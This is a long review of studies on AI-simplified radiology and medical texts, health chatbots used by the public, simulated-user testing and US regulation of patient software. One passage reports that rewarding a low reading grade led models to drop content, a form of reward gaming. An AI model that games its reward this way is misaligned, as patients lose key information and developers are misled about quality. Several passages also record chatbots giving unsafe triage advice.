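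Patients took a median of 2 minutes to read a simplified report and 7 minutes to read a standard one. The odds of a better comprehension rating were 13.28 times as high in the simplified group. If half the patients with standard reports had said they understood them well, an odds ratio of that size would mean that about 93 percent of the simplified group had said the same.

These differences are very large and come from actual cancer patients, which is unusual in this research. But patients could see which kind of report they had, and because assignment alternated, staff could tell which group the next patient would join. The researchers also did not ask patients what the reports said. Radiologists found severe omissions in 4 of the 100 simplified reports. A patient reading one of those had no way to notice what was missing and may have found the report especially easy to read.

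Alabed, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports*, combined 38 studies of scan reports that language models had rewritten, with 387 lay evaluators. On a five-point scale, lay readers rated the understandability of the original reports at 2.16 on average and the simplified ones at 4.04. The 87 percent improvement that Alabed and colleagues report means little because the scale starts at 1. When the same people rated both versions, the gap was 2.00 points. These scores all measure self-rated understanding, and Alabed and colleagues call for future studies to test comprehension with questions.

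Researchers have continued to rely on ratings since then. *Perceived communication quality of a standardized neuroradiology report following AI-based simplification*, a randomized and blinded study, measured readers' impressions of a single report. Serna, Yu and colleagues surveyed 1,815 US adults about invented lung cancer screening results, including a clear result and one that showed no cancer but had complicated findings of other kinds. According to *AI Summaries Clarify Lung Screening Results*, AI summaries improved comprehension and confidence about next steps and reduced self-rated anxiety. *Advancing Patient-Centered Radiology Reporting with LLMs*, a page by Sohn Lab, the research group behind the survey, says the summaries "significantly improved understanding", but the published paper's title calls the measure "self-reported comprehension".

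In the lung survey, people with lower English and health literacy reported the largest benefits. Cheng (2026), in *Large language models (LLMs) substantially improved patient comprehension of discharge summaries*, describes a study by Kumar and colleagues with the same pattern. Larger gains for low-literacy readers would be a strong argument for using AI texts, but people who find the original hardest also have the most room to report an improvement. The evidence from tests is less encouraging, since in the consent form trial by Emanuel and colleagues, the 14-page form raised scores overall but not among participants with less education.

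### Scan reports with a quiz

Alarifi, Almanaa and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports*, randomly assigned 803 people to read either a radiologist's report on a brain scan or a version simplified by ChatGPT 5.2. To find a prompt that a patient might type, they asked ChatGPT to list likely requests, then had ChatGPT and Google's Gemini rank them. Both ranked "Can you explain this radiology report in simple terms?" first. After reading, participants took a seven-question quiz on the report and rated their worry.

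Readers of the simplified report averaged 5.78 correct answers, compared with 5.61 for readers of the original. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007), but it is small, at about 0.12 standard deviations, or one extra correct answer for every six readers. Anxiety was almost identical in the two groups, at 3.24 and 3.23.

The gain was small partly because readers of the original already got 80 percent of the questions right. About 82 percent of participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and the quiz may have been easy. Yet only 27 percent reached the "adequate" category on a standard test of health literacy, surprisingly few for such an educated group. Participants earned 25 cents for the whole survey, so many may have hurried through the literacy test.

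Alarifi and colleagues found that participants who scored higher on the quiz were slightly more anxious (a correlation of 0.18), and those with higher health literacy were also more anxious (0.28). They call this the "paradox of clarity" and suggest that medical jargon may protect patients from worrying about findings whose significance they cannot judge. These correlations cannot show that understanding caused the anxiety. Quiz scores account for only about 3 percent of the variation in anxiety, and people who read carefully may both score higher and react more strongly. The randomized comparison cannot settle the question either. If understanding did cause worry at the rate the 0.18 correlation implies, a gain of 0.12 standard deviations in understanding would raise anxiety by only about 0.02 standard deviations, too little to detect with 803 participants.

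Other trials that tested understanding found larger benefits. In *Improving patient communication and understanding of medical reports through text simplification*, simplified reports raised scores by 20 percentage points, about eight times the gain in the brain scan trial. Readers of the original reports scored lower than those in the brain scan trial, so there was much more room to improve. *Multidimensional evaluation of large language models in radiology report readability* (2026) compared three models on 320 reports, then tried simplified reports on 800 patients in a clinical setting. Both self-rated and tested understanding appeared to improve, and anxiety fell. Better-educated patients understood more. The models' output was inconsistent and left out anatomical details. The invented lung text, "a small spot in your right lung", similarly leaves out the spot's size and exact location,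 which the patient might need when asking another doctor about the result.

### Errors per thousand reports

Thirteen of the studies that Alabed and colleagues combined recorded how many simplified reports contained any error, including wrong, missing and invented information. Only two counted clinically significant errors, which could change what a patient believes about the diagnosis or how serious it is. The table gives their results and those of the Munich trial as errors per 1,000 reports. The confidence intervals for the Munich trial come from the exact method that the FDA used for naloxone.

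| Type of error | Evidence | Reports affected per 1,000 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any error | 13 studies, 7,774 reports | 72 | 51–100 |
| Clinically significant error | 2 studies, 4,037 reports | 9 | 6–15 |
| Any factual error, Munich | 100 reports | 60 | 22–126 |
| Severe factual error, Munich | 100 reports | 40 | 11–99 |
| Severe omission, Munich | 100 reports | 40 | 11–99 |

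The estimate of 72 per 1,000 depends on the pooling method. Reviewers found errors in 353 of the 7,774 reports, or 45 per 1,000. The pooled estimate is higher because the method gives small studies more weight than their share of the reports, and small studies tended to have higher error rates.

The estimate of 9 per 1,000 is less precise than it looks. It is based on 38 faulty reports from two of the 38 studies, and two studies are too few to estimate reliably how much the rate varies between hospitals, models or reviewers. In the Munich trial, between four and eight of the 100 reports had at least one severe fault, depending on how often severe factual errors and severe omissions occurred in the same report. That sample is small, and a "severe" error in Munich may not match a "clinically significant" one elsewhere. But a hospital that released 50,000 such reports a year without review could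 expect about 450 with a serious error at 9 per 1,000, and at least 2,000 at the Munich rate.

Clinicians in the reviewed studies gave simplified reports an average of 4.45 out of 5 for accuracy and 4.53 for completeness, but only 3.93 for whether they would release the report to a patient and 3.79 for whether it was free of potential harm.

Mass General Research Institute's *Using AI to Simplify Neuroradiology Reports Without Losing Accuracy* describes a 2026 study in which two neuroradiologists checked AI summaries and found few clinically relevant errors. Certified interpreters did not rank the AI's Spanish translations significantly above or below those by human experts. The summaries were more neutral and less fearful in tone than the original reports. A calmer tone is welcome when a finding is harmless, but some patients need to be worried enough to book the next scan.

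A comprehension test can catch both errors and unclear wording in a simplified report if researchers mark the answers against the original report. Suppose the simplified version says "no follow-up needed" when the original recommends a scan in six months. Readers who repeat the error would be marked wrong against the original, but correct against the simplified version.

### Simplifying other health texts

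*Large Language Model–Based Simplification of Digital Therapeutics Explanations* (Seo, Yook and colleagues, 2026) reports two online experiments in South Korea on the documents that companies write to explain digital therapeutics, which are software programs that treat a health condition. One experiment had 500 people who had trouble sleeping, and the other had 500 smokers. In each, half read the company's document and half read a version written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and checked by three psychiatrists.

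Self-rated understanding of the insomnia program, on a scale from 0 to 4, rose from 1.29 to 1.61 among readers of the AI version and from 1.34 to 1.38 among readers of the original. The results for smokers were similar. Even after people read the AI version, their average rating was below the middle of the scale. The AI version had clearer paragraphs and emphasized key points, while the researchers showed the original as plain text, so some of the gain may come from layout, which also mattered a great deal in the Bondronat study.

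*LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger trial at Google that did test understanding. It had 4,563 participants and used 31 short texts from six subject areas. Some texts came from PubMed, a database of biomedical research papers, and others covered subjects such as law and finance. People with a background in a subject could not take part in the section on that subject. Participants read the original text, a simplified version by Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, or both, then answered two questions per text, each with five possible answers. Some could look at the text while answering and others could not.

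Participants who could see the text answered 44.3 percent of questions correctly with the originals and 48.2 percent with the simplified versions, a gain of 3.9 points (confidence interval 1.6 to 6.3). Hiding the text lowered scores by up to 9 points in both groups, but simplification still raised them by about 4 points.

Gains were largest for biomedical texts, at 14.6 points (8.7 to 20.6), compared with 5.5 for finance and 3.5 for law. The biggest single improvement, 38 points, came on a question about a disease that combines lung scarring with emphysema. The AI version replaced "emphysematous destruction of lung parenchyma" with "damage to the lung tissue from emphysema", followed by an explanation of emphysema.

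This is good evidence that AI can make medical writing easier to understand than technical prose. It does not show that readers understood the AI texts well, since across all subjects they got more than half the questions wrong, and guessing alone would get 20 percent right. European regulators would want 80 percent correct on every question about a medicine leaflet. Comparing the results with that target is a little unfair, because paid survey participants have a reason to hurry and few of the passages gave readers any advice. One described experiments on alcohol and the drug semaglutide in rats and mice. Still, a trial comparing two texts can show which is better without showing that either is good enough, which is why regulators set a target level.

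Guidroz and colleagues had hoped to use open-ended questions, as European testers do, but they used multiple choice because many people in pilot studies typed answers too short to be useful. European testers interview people, so they can ask a follow-up question when an answer is vague, which is usually not possible with an online form.

The tool's developers also weighed clarity against completeness when they refined its instructions over 824 rounds. In each round, other Gemini models scored the simplified texts for readability from 1 to 10, then subtracted 0.4 points for an invented fact and 0.2 for leaving out an entire claim. Instructions that made the tool drop one claim from every text would therefore have won if they raised average readability by more than 0.2 points. This trade may be reasonable for a general reader, but a patient could miss the advice to come back for a scan, so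 a tool for patients would need a much heavier penalty for losing a key message.

### AI summaries and human ones

A plain text usually does better than a technical one, so comparing AI text with a plain text written by a person is a harder test. Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, took 50 scientific abstracts that already had plain-language summaries written by people and had GPT-4 write six summaries of each. Four sets of instructions each emphasized a single quality, such as simplicity or faithfulness to the source, one combined all four, and one emphasized none.

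The researchers recruited 150 people without medical training through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Participants read a summary, answered three multiple-choice questions on the study's motivation, methods and results, and wrote down what they remembered after the summary disappeared. They also rated the summary's quality without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

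Readers rated the AI summaries about as highly as the human ones, and no AI version was rated significantly better on any quality. But people who had read a human summary answered significantly more multiple-choice questions correctly, though recall did not differ significantly. Readability formulas would have wrongly favored the AI summaries, since they scored every AI version as easier to read than the human ones. The summaries GPT-4 wrote when asked for simplicity got the lowest ratings for simplicity.

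The data have weaknesses. Of 1,750 responses, 1,346 were complete, and only 459 remained after the researchers removed people who failed an attention check or finished unusually quickly or slowly. They compared scores using the larger set, which included those people. Another language model, Llama 3, wrote the questions, although people checked them. The study does not show why the human summaries worked better, but they were shorter, which may have made the important points easier to find.

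If the researchers had collected only ratings, they would have concluded that AI summaries were as good as human ones. *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews* describes a randomized, blinded trial that used ratings as outcomes. (Cochrane publishes reviews of medical evidence.) Assessors rated how well informed they felt, how easy the text was to read and whether it had the right amount of detail, and judged whether it was good enough to publish. A summary could do well on all of these and still give readers a wrong idea of the results.

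A year later, Guo worked on *ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026), a study in which an AI system did better than human experts. The study recruited 50 people without medical training. Each first read three Cochrane summaries written by human experts. For three other reviews, they asked a GPT-5.2 chatbot at least three questions, and the model then wrote a summary that took those questions into account. Medical reviewers had chosen the comprehension questions for both sets of summaries.

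Participants averaged 9.83 after the personalized summaries and 9.03 after the expert ones, a gain of 0.80 (0.21 to 1.39). Twenty-seven of the 50 did better with the AI and 13 did worse, most of them by a single point. In some of the larger drops, the conversation had led the reader away from the main findings and into speculation.

The study does not show that personalized text caused the gain. Participants talked to a chatbot about the topic before reading the personalized summary, but read the expert summaries without that help. Everyone read the expert summaries first, so practice may have raised later scores, although the researchers found no steady improvement within either half. Only 50 of the 83 people who completed the first stage finished the study, and they may be more patient readers than those who left.

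Personalization also reduced accuracy. In a separate comparison, GPT-5.2 wrote summaries with and without a profile of the reader. An automated check found that the source supported 97.6 percent of the simplified claims without a profile and 95.2 percent with one. The model also added explanations, such as definitions. Using five PubMed excerpts, the checker could confirm 64.2 percent of these without a profile and 50.9 percent with one. An unconfirmed explanation may still be true, since five excerpts cannot cover everything, but the drop suggests that tailoring a text leads the model to add more unverified material.

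### Where ratings and test scores part

Several of these studies measured both readers' opinions and their knowledge. In *Accuracy, readability, and understandability of large language models for prostate cancer information*, which also measured both, 514 people judged simplified AI texts on nine situations involving prostate cancer. The table shows the two kinds of result side by side.

| Study | What readers said | What the questions showed |
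|---|---|---|
| Guidroz and colleagues | Simplified texts easier by 0.33 points on a five-point scale | 3.9 points more answers correct |
| Guo and colleagues | AI and human summaries about equally good | Human summaries understood better |
| Chan and colleagues | Personalized AI summaries better on all nine qualities | Personalized AI summaries understood better |
| *Accuracy, readability, and understandability of large language models for prostate cancer information* | At least 89.5 percent found each text clear | 63.0 percent understood one text correctly |

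Ratings and scores mostly agree on whether a simplified text is better than a technical original, but they agree much less on how large the improvement is. In the Google trial, readers became significantly more confident in their answers about biology and literature, but the researchers did not list either subject among those with notable gains in accuracy. Guidroz and colleagues concluded that greater confidence is "not a good proxy for comprehension".

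In the prostate cancer results, at least 89.5 percent of readers called the text on the first situation clear, but 37 percent misunderstood it. Even if everyone who didn't call it clear (at most 10.5 percent) misunderstood it, at least 26.5 percent of readers called it clear and still misunderstood it. A satisfaction survey would count these readers as successes.

Some evidence also supports ratings as a measure of comprehension. Guo and colleagues found that when a reader rated a summary one standard deviation higher, the share of correct answers rose by 3.7 to 4.8 percentage points, depending on which quality was rated. Ratings of faithfulness to the source had the strongest link to correct answers, and ratings of simplicity had the weakest. Chan and colleagues, by contrast, found no correlation between people's ratings and their scores.

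The two results are compatible. Guo and colleagues used a statistical model that accounted for differences in readers' scores and in the difficulty of the abstracts. Chan and colleagues compared 50 people with one another, and people differ in how generously they rate anything. With so few participants, their study could also have missed a modest true correlation of 0.3. Developers can reasonably use low ratings to find passages that need work, but high ratings are poor evidence that a text is ready for patients, because the link between ratings and comprehension is weak and some of the most confident readers are mistaken. In the study by Guo and colleagues, 21 percent of people who called themselves experts on the topic got all three questions right, compared with 53 percent of those who had never come across it.

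In the same study, only one of ten automated measures significantly predicted readers' scores in the stricter set of responses. That measure, QAEval, generates questions from a reference text and checks whether a program can find the answers in the summary. Word-overlap measures, which developers often use because they are easy to compute, did not predict scores in that set. An automated quiz could therefore help developers discard bad drafts before they pay for human readers, but QAEval's results were about as weakly linked to readers' scores as the ratings were.

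### Checked texts, imaginary patients and older models

In most of these trials, readers had little at stake. Participants in the brain scan trial read about someone else's scan, and those in the lung survey imagined their results. Real patients may read more carefully because the report is about them, or less well because they are frightened. The effect on anxiety is especially hard to judge from imaginary cases. Anxiety fell in the study with 800 patients and in the lung survey, but stayed the same in the brain scan trial.

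Clinicians also checked many of the texts before anyone read them. Radiologists had reviewed the reports rated in the Munich trial, and three psychiatrists had reviewed the insomnia and smoking texts. *Large Language Models in Radiologist–Patient Communication*, a narrative review, identified 28 studies of patient summaries within supervised workflows, and the amount of revision the drafts needed varied with the clinical context. Results from reviewed texts apply to a tool like Epic's Art, where a clinician can correct the draft, but much less to a patient who pastes a report into a chatbot at home. None of the studies that Alabed and colleagues reviewed looked at patients using AI on their own reports. Philipp Prucker, who led the Munich trial, warned that without a specialist's check patients could receive wrong information about their illness, according to The ASCO Post's *AI Simplifies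 Patients' Comprehension of CT Reports* (2025). The researchers advised patients not to use chatbots to simplify reports without a physician's help.

The trials tested older models than those patients use now. Thirty-five of the 38 studies in the review used OpenAI's GPT models, most often GPT-4, and the newest model in any of these trials was GPT-5.2. Accuracy has improved quickly. In the review, clinicians rated the accuracy of GPT-4's reports 4.77 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.09 for GPT-3.5. Current models probably make fewer errors than the table of errors suggests, and their summaries may not compare as poorly with human ones as GPT-4's did.

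Some hospitals prefer small open models that they can run on their own computers, which keeps patient data inside the hospital. Healthcare in Europe's *AI tools to simplify medical reports for patients* (2026) describes a study in Madrid that tested four families of these models on 50 medical reports. All four left out important clinical details, invented or altered facts, and produced disjointed text. The researchers measured readability and consistency with software and did not test the simplified reports on patients.

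## Health chatbots: what happened when the public used them

Someone who asks a chatbot about a stomach ache has to supply the facts and may not know which ones matter, whereas a tool that simplifies a scan report is given a complete document. Two people with the same illness can get very different explanations because only one of them mentioned a fever. A test of a chatbot therefore has to cover what users typed as well as what they understood.

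*CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a KFF poll in which 41 percent of people who use AI for health information said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider.

### A trial with ten invented illnesses

Bean, Payne and colleagues (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, 2026) tested chatbots with 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024. They registered their design and analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards.

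Each participant imagined being the patient in up to two of ten scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema with friends. Participants said which health service they needed, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance, and listed all the medical conditions they considered relevant. Three doctors had agreed on the right service for each scenario, and four others had listed the plausible conditions. Naming any one of those conditions counted as correct. A participant who understood bad advice would still get these questions wrong, so the answers reflect the whole conversation, not just the clarity of the chatbot's text.

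The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the internet before it answers), or whatever they would normally use at home. Most people in this last group, the control group, used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the UK's National Health Service site. Each group produced 600 answers. Separately, the researchers gave each model the full scenarios and asked it the same questions.

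| Share of cases (%) | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone chose the right service | 64.7 | 48.8 | 55.5 |
| Participant using the model chose the right service | under 44.2 | under 44.2 | under 44.2 |
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
| Model mentioned a relevant condition to the participant | 65.7 | 67.0 | 73.2 |
| Participant using the model named a relevant condition | under 34.5 | under 34.5 | under 34.5 |

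The control group chose the right service about as often as the chatbot users and was more likely to name a relevant condition. Its odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high, so if a third of chatbot users named one, about 47 percent of the control group did. People who had used GPT-4o were nevertheless more likely than the control group to say they would recommend AI to family or friends for medical purposes, so using it had apparently raised their opinion of chatbots.

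### What users left out and what they took away

Participants often left out information the models needed. Averaged over the three models, a relevant condition came up in 95 percent of answers when the model had the whole scenario, but in only 69 percent of conversations with participants. Bean and colleagues read 30 randomly chosen transcripts and found that 16 opening messages gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those conversations the user added symptoms later, and in the other nine they never did. One participant with the gallstones scenario did not mention where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, details that could have pointed to gallstones.

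Two participants described the headache to GPT-4o in similar words, and both mentioned a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency, but only the second participant had said the headache came on suddenly, a warning sign of bleeding around the brain, so the model may have been responding to a real difference. The first participant still got dangerous advice, which a question about how the headache started might have prevented.

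The models also made mistakes. In one conversation, a model recommended calling both an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency number.

In about half of the conversations in which a model mentioned a relevant condition, the participant's final answer did not include one. Models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 percent were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7 percent were correct, so they did little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. One participant explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

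In *How sensitive do we want AI to be?*, Amelung, Bean and colleagues (2026) had two experts rate 12 of the trial's conversations on a scale designed for judging how doctors communicate. The chatbots were generally polite but rarely asked the targeted questions a doctor would have asked to find out how serious the symptoms were. One user who had reported months of pain and recent vomiting asked twice whether they needed to be seen that day, and both times the chatbot replied that it could not find any information on this. The researchers had picked the longest conversations for two scenarios, and these may also have been the most troubled, so the ratings do not show how common such failures were.

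Participants in the trial described symptoms from a written scenario rather than their own. Someone with real gallstone pain would probably say where it hurts, although fear or embarrassment could lead them to leave out something else. The models also had an advantage when tested without users, because the scenario set out the facts in order. But neither point explains why chatbot users were worse at naming conditions than the control group, which worked from the same scenarios.

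### Exams and simulated patients as substitutes

Developers often test chatbots with exam questions or simulated users instead of people. Bean and colleagues checked whether either would have predicted their results.

The researchers tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a widely used set of medical licensing exam questions. The models usually scored above 60 percent, the approximate pass mark for humans, and their scores exceeded participants' accuracy in 56 of 60 comparisons. Exam scores were largely uncorrelated with participants' results, so they were a poor guide to which scenarios people would find hard. In several cases a model scored above 80 percent on the exam while fewer than 20 percent of the people using it answered correctly.

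For the simulation, GPT-4o played the patient. It received a scenario and instructions to act like someone without medical knowledge, talked to one of the three models, and answered the same questions as the human participants. These simulated users chose the right service 57.3 percent of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, well above the human results. They also behaved too uniformly. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated users chose the right service or all ten chose the wrong one.

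Simulated users could still be useful if they found the same scenarios difficult as people do. With GPT-4o as the chatbot, when simulated users scored 30 points higher on one scenario than on another at choosing a service, people scored only about 10 points higher, with a wide margin of error. The relationship was similar or weaker for the other two models. There was no relationship for naming conditions.

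Bean and colleagues used a single simulator with a short instruction, and better simulators might match real users more closely. But research from 2026 outside health care suggests the problem is more general. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on 165 tasks. It found that the simulated users were too cooperative and showed too little frustration or ambiguity, which made AI systems look more successful than they were with people. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026), which draws on about 1,000 real conversations in 16 fields, also warns that simulation can make chatbots look better than they are.

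*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on retail tasks. The simulated users made AI systems look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks and worse on hard ones. They were least accurate at imitating speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. If the same is true in health care, developers who test only on simulated patients will learn least about some of the patients a chatbot is most likely to misunderstand.

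Simulated patients can still find faults cheaply. *SIM-UT* (2026) describes using them to test medical triage chatbots, which advise people how urgently they need care, in Kenya, South Africa and India. The researchers based the simulated patients on real conversations, and local teams checked them. Developers then corrected unsafe behavior by adding rules to the chatbot's instructions and changing how the software routed cases. The researchers say developers should recheck these fixes whenever the underlying model changes, and that live monitoring is still necessary. The marking was also open to dispute. When a chatbot sent a case of vaginal bleeding for clinician review instead of to emergency care, the evaluators called it "one tier below" the right answer, while the project's clinical lead called it "a miss".

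Developers can use simulated patients to find what to fix before testing with people, but a good score with simulated patients is weak evidence that real patients will understand or act correctly.

### The same evidence, asked about differently

A patient who hopes that a treatment works may ask a different question from one who doubts it. Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured how much the wording of the question changes the answer when the evidence stays the same, in *This Treatment Works, Right?* They gave eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, summaries of clinical trials and asked pairs of questions such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?", filling in real treatments and conditions. They then used another model to classify which conclusion each answer supported.

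When the researchers asked a question once with positive framing and once with negative framing, the two answers supported the same conclusion in 72.0 percent of pairs. Language models can give different answers even to identical questions, so the researchers also asked the positive version twice. Those answers agreed in 76.2 percent of pairs. Changing the framing therefore reduced agreement by about four percentage points, a modest effect but too consistent across the thousands of pairs to be chance.

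The researchers also scripted four-turn conversations in which an imaginary user asked about a treatment, passed on a friend's experience and online testimonials, drew a conclusion and finally announced a decision. Agreement was 78.4 percent when two conversations leaned the same way and 70.7 percent when they leaned in opposite directions, a gap of 7.7 points, compared with 3.0 points for single questions. Models were no more sensitive to framing with plain wording than with technical wording.

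Asking exactly the same question twice led to matching conclusions 76.2 percent of the time, and this inconsistency may matter more for testing than the effect of framing. Some of the conflicts may be errors by the model that judged the answers, and the questions came from templates, not patients. Still, a test that shows readers one answer to each question could easily miss a bad one. For the lung nodule, testers would need to collect several answers to "Is it cancer?" and several more to "It isn't cancer, is it?"

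### A chatbot trained on quiz scores

A chatbot can also check patients' understanding during the conversation, as a clinician does in teach-back. *Chatbot To Help Patients Understand Their Health* (Jang, Tran and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, NoteAid-Chatbot, which talks patients through their hospital discharge notes and asks them questions along the way. It is based on a small version of Meta's Llama 3.2 so that it might one day run on a phone.

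The training needed almost no human labor. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote 10,000 invented discharge notes, each with a sample conversation and a multiple-choice quiz. The researchers first trained the chatbot to imitate the conversations for 8,000 notes. For the other 2,000, they used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. The chatbot explained a note to a simulated patient, also played by GPT-4o-mini, which then took the quiz. The quiz score determined the reward. The chatbot's messages became shorter during this stage. Over the whole training, their Flesch-Kincaid grade fell from 10.8 to 7.2, mostly during the imitation stage.

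Rewarding a low reading grade led models to drop content in the REPQA experiment, so rewarding quiz scores is a better idea. But that approach depends on the simulated patient. GPT-4o-mini, in that role, can probably define a blood thinner before the conversation starts, so it may pass the quiz after an explanation that a real patient wouldn't understand.

Jang and colleagues also tested the chatbot with people, but only 13, all university students. Each student played the patient and spent 15 minutes chatting with an expert, a non-expert or the chatbot about a real discharge note that the student could not see. The students then answered questions that experts had written. The four who talked to an expert averaged 75.0 percent, the four who talked to the chatbot 71.9 percent, and the five who talked to a non-expert 65.0 percent.

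The groups were far too small to support the researchers' conclusion that the chatbot teaches better than non-experts. Each quiz had five to ten questions, so one to three more correct answers among four students would produce the gap. No group simply read the note, so the study cannot show whether the conversation helped more than reading would have. Nor can it show whether the conversation would help a patient who reads poorly, because all the groups had scored high on a health literacy test. Jang and colleagues had not yet built in a way to detect invented information, and they advise against using the chatbot without human oversight.

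A simpler approach is to have the chatbot ask for more details before it answers. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes four studies with 163 people in all. In the earlier studies, participants valued such questions even when they had to wait several turns for an answer, so the researchers built a "Wayfinding AI" that asks for details first. In a randomized, blinded comparison, participants rated it more helpful and relevant than an ordinary chatbot, but these ratings don't measure how well they understood its answers.

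### Does the finding hold for newer models?

Another randomized trial broadly agrees with Bean and colleagues' study. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, participants judged how urgently a case needed care, then consulted either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-checking app that asks users a series of questions. Accuracy rose from 53.2 to 64.5 percent with Ada but stayed at about 54 percent with ChatGPT. Software can therefore help people with these decisions, perhaps more easily when it controls the questioning. Even with Ada, participants who started out wrong and received correct advice switched to the right answer only 37 percent of the time. They often failed to use correct information, like the chatbot users who overlooked a relevant condition in the conversation.

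The models in Bean and colleagues' trial date from 2024, and newer ones ask more questions. In July 2026, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues sent messages from four invented patients to current OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models (*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, 2026). Of the 12 first replies, 8 included at least three questions relevant to urgency, but 9 included home-care advice before the patient had answered anything.

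One patient wrote "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning". The patient later mentioned having diabetes and skipping insulin, which can cause a life-threatening emergency. None of the three models' first replies included a question about long-term illnesses or regular medicines, and one recommended toast and bananas. A patient who read only that reply might have stayed at home instead of seeking emergency care.

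Hua and colleagues then added a short instruction telling the models to ask a few important questions before giving advice. With this instruction, none of the 12 first replies gave home-care advice, but only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about illnesses or medicines straight away. Four cases are too few to compare models or estimate how often such failures occur, but they show that a company can change how a chatbot first responds by adding a paragraph. A comprehension test of the model without that paragraph would therefore provide little information about the product.

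Researchers also disagree about how well current systems judge urgency. *CARE-Bench* cites a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6 percent of clear emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, object that the study forced the model to pick a letter from A to D and did not let it ask questions. In their own test of an asthma emergency, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to pick a letter, and in all 25 when it could answer in its own words.

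That is a strong objection to the 51.6 percent figure, although Fraile Navarro and colleagues had no access to ChatGPT Health. Across their 17 scenarios, five models picked the right level of urgency 70.1 percent of the time when the messages resembled a patient's, compared with 63.6 percent in the exam format. The researchers wrote the patients' messages themselves, and two of the five models graded the replies, so the study does not show what a worried person would type or do next.

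The best reason to expect improvement is the experiment by Chan and colleagues, in which readers did better with summaries that GPT-5.2 had tailored to them after a conversation than with expert summaries. But the model was given the full review and did not need to get the facts from the reader, which is where many conversations in the Oxford trial failed.

The percentages in the Oxford trial describe chatbots from 2024 and should not be used as estimates for those of late 2026. Poor questioning is likely to hurt newer models' results less, but a more knowledgeable model alone does not help users recognize which of its suggestions matters. The trial's finding about methods is less dated. The 2026 research on simulated users supports it, and the tests of newer models by Hua and by Fraile Navarro and colleagues cannot overturn it because they included no members of the public.

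## What AI health tools must show today

As of early December 2026, none of the main rules on medical software in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom requires the maker of an AI explanation tool to test it on readers. FDA could ask for such a test if a tool counts as a medical device, and it already requires one for consumer genetic reports, which it regulates as devices. Many explanation tools fall near the edge of the device definition or outside it, and companies can release those outside it without showing FDA anything.

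### When patient software counts as a device

In US law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating, curing, mitigating or preventing disease. In 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act removed some software from this definition. FDA's *Examples of Software Functions That Are NOT Medical Devices*, an undated list on the agency's website, includes portals that display lab results and a professional's findings, with general background information about them. It also includes medical dictionaries and software for general patient education, even if the software selects material to suit the patient. Software that displays results loses its exemption if its maker intends it to interpret or analyze them.

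For the lung nodule, displaying the radiologist's report or linking to a general page about nodules is clearly exempt. An AI version that replaces "nodule" with "small spot" and repeats the radiologist's advice can reasonably be called a kind of translation. But within a minute, the patient could ask the chatbot, "Do I really need the second scan?" and it could answer, "At your age, probably not," which interprets the finding and makes a recommendation.

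FDA is clearer about recommendations. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on January 29 to replace a version only three weeks old, explains which decision support software is not a device. The software must meet all four of these criteria:

1. It does not analyze medical images, or signals such as continuous glucose readings.
2. It works from medical information, such as a lab result or a written radiology report.
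3. It gives recommendations to a health professional, without replacing that person's judgment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently.

A tool for patients cannot meet the third criterion. FDA therefore treats software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers as a device.

These rules affect Epic's two tools differently. Art's drafts go to a clinician first. FDA lists patient summaries, such as discharge papers, as examples of output that meets the third criterion. It does not intend to enforce device rules on software that summarizes a radiologist's written findings, even if the summary includes a specific diagnostic recommendation, as long as a professional reviews and finalizes it. Emmie answers patients directly, so its regulatory status depends on whether its answers amount to recommendations and on what Epic claims for it.

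Even when software counts as a device, FDA generally does not enforce device rules on it if it helps patients manage their own condition without suggesting specific treatments. Makers of such software do not need to submit evidence to FDA before release. In the January guidance, the agency said it intended to stay consistent with its existing policies on software for patients.

### Wellness products

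FDA also does not intend to check whether low-risk wellness products are devices or meet device rules. Under its guidance *General Wellness* (2026), issued on January 6, these are products for purposes such as fitness, sleep or stress management, or for healthy habits that may reduce the risk or impact of certain chronic diseases. FDA adds that inclusion under the policy does not show that a product is safe or effective.

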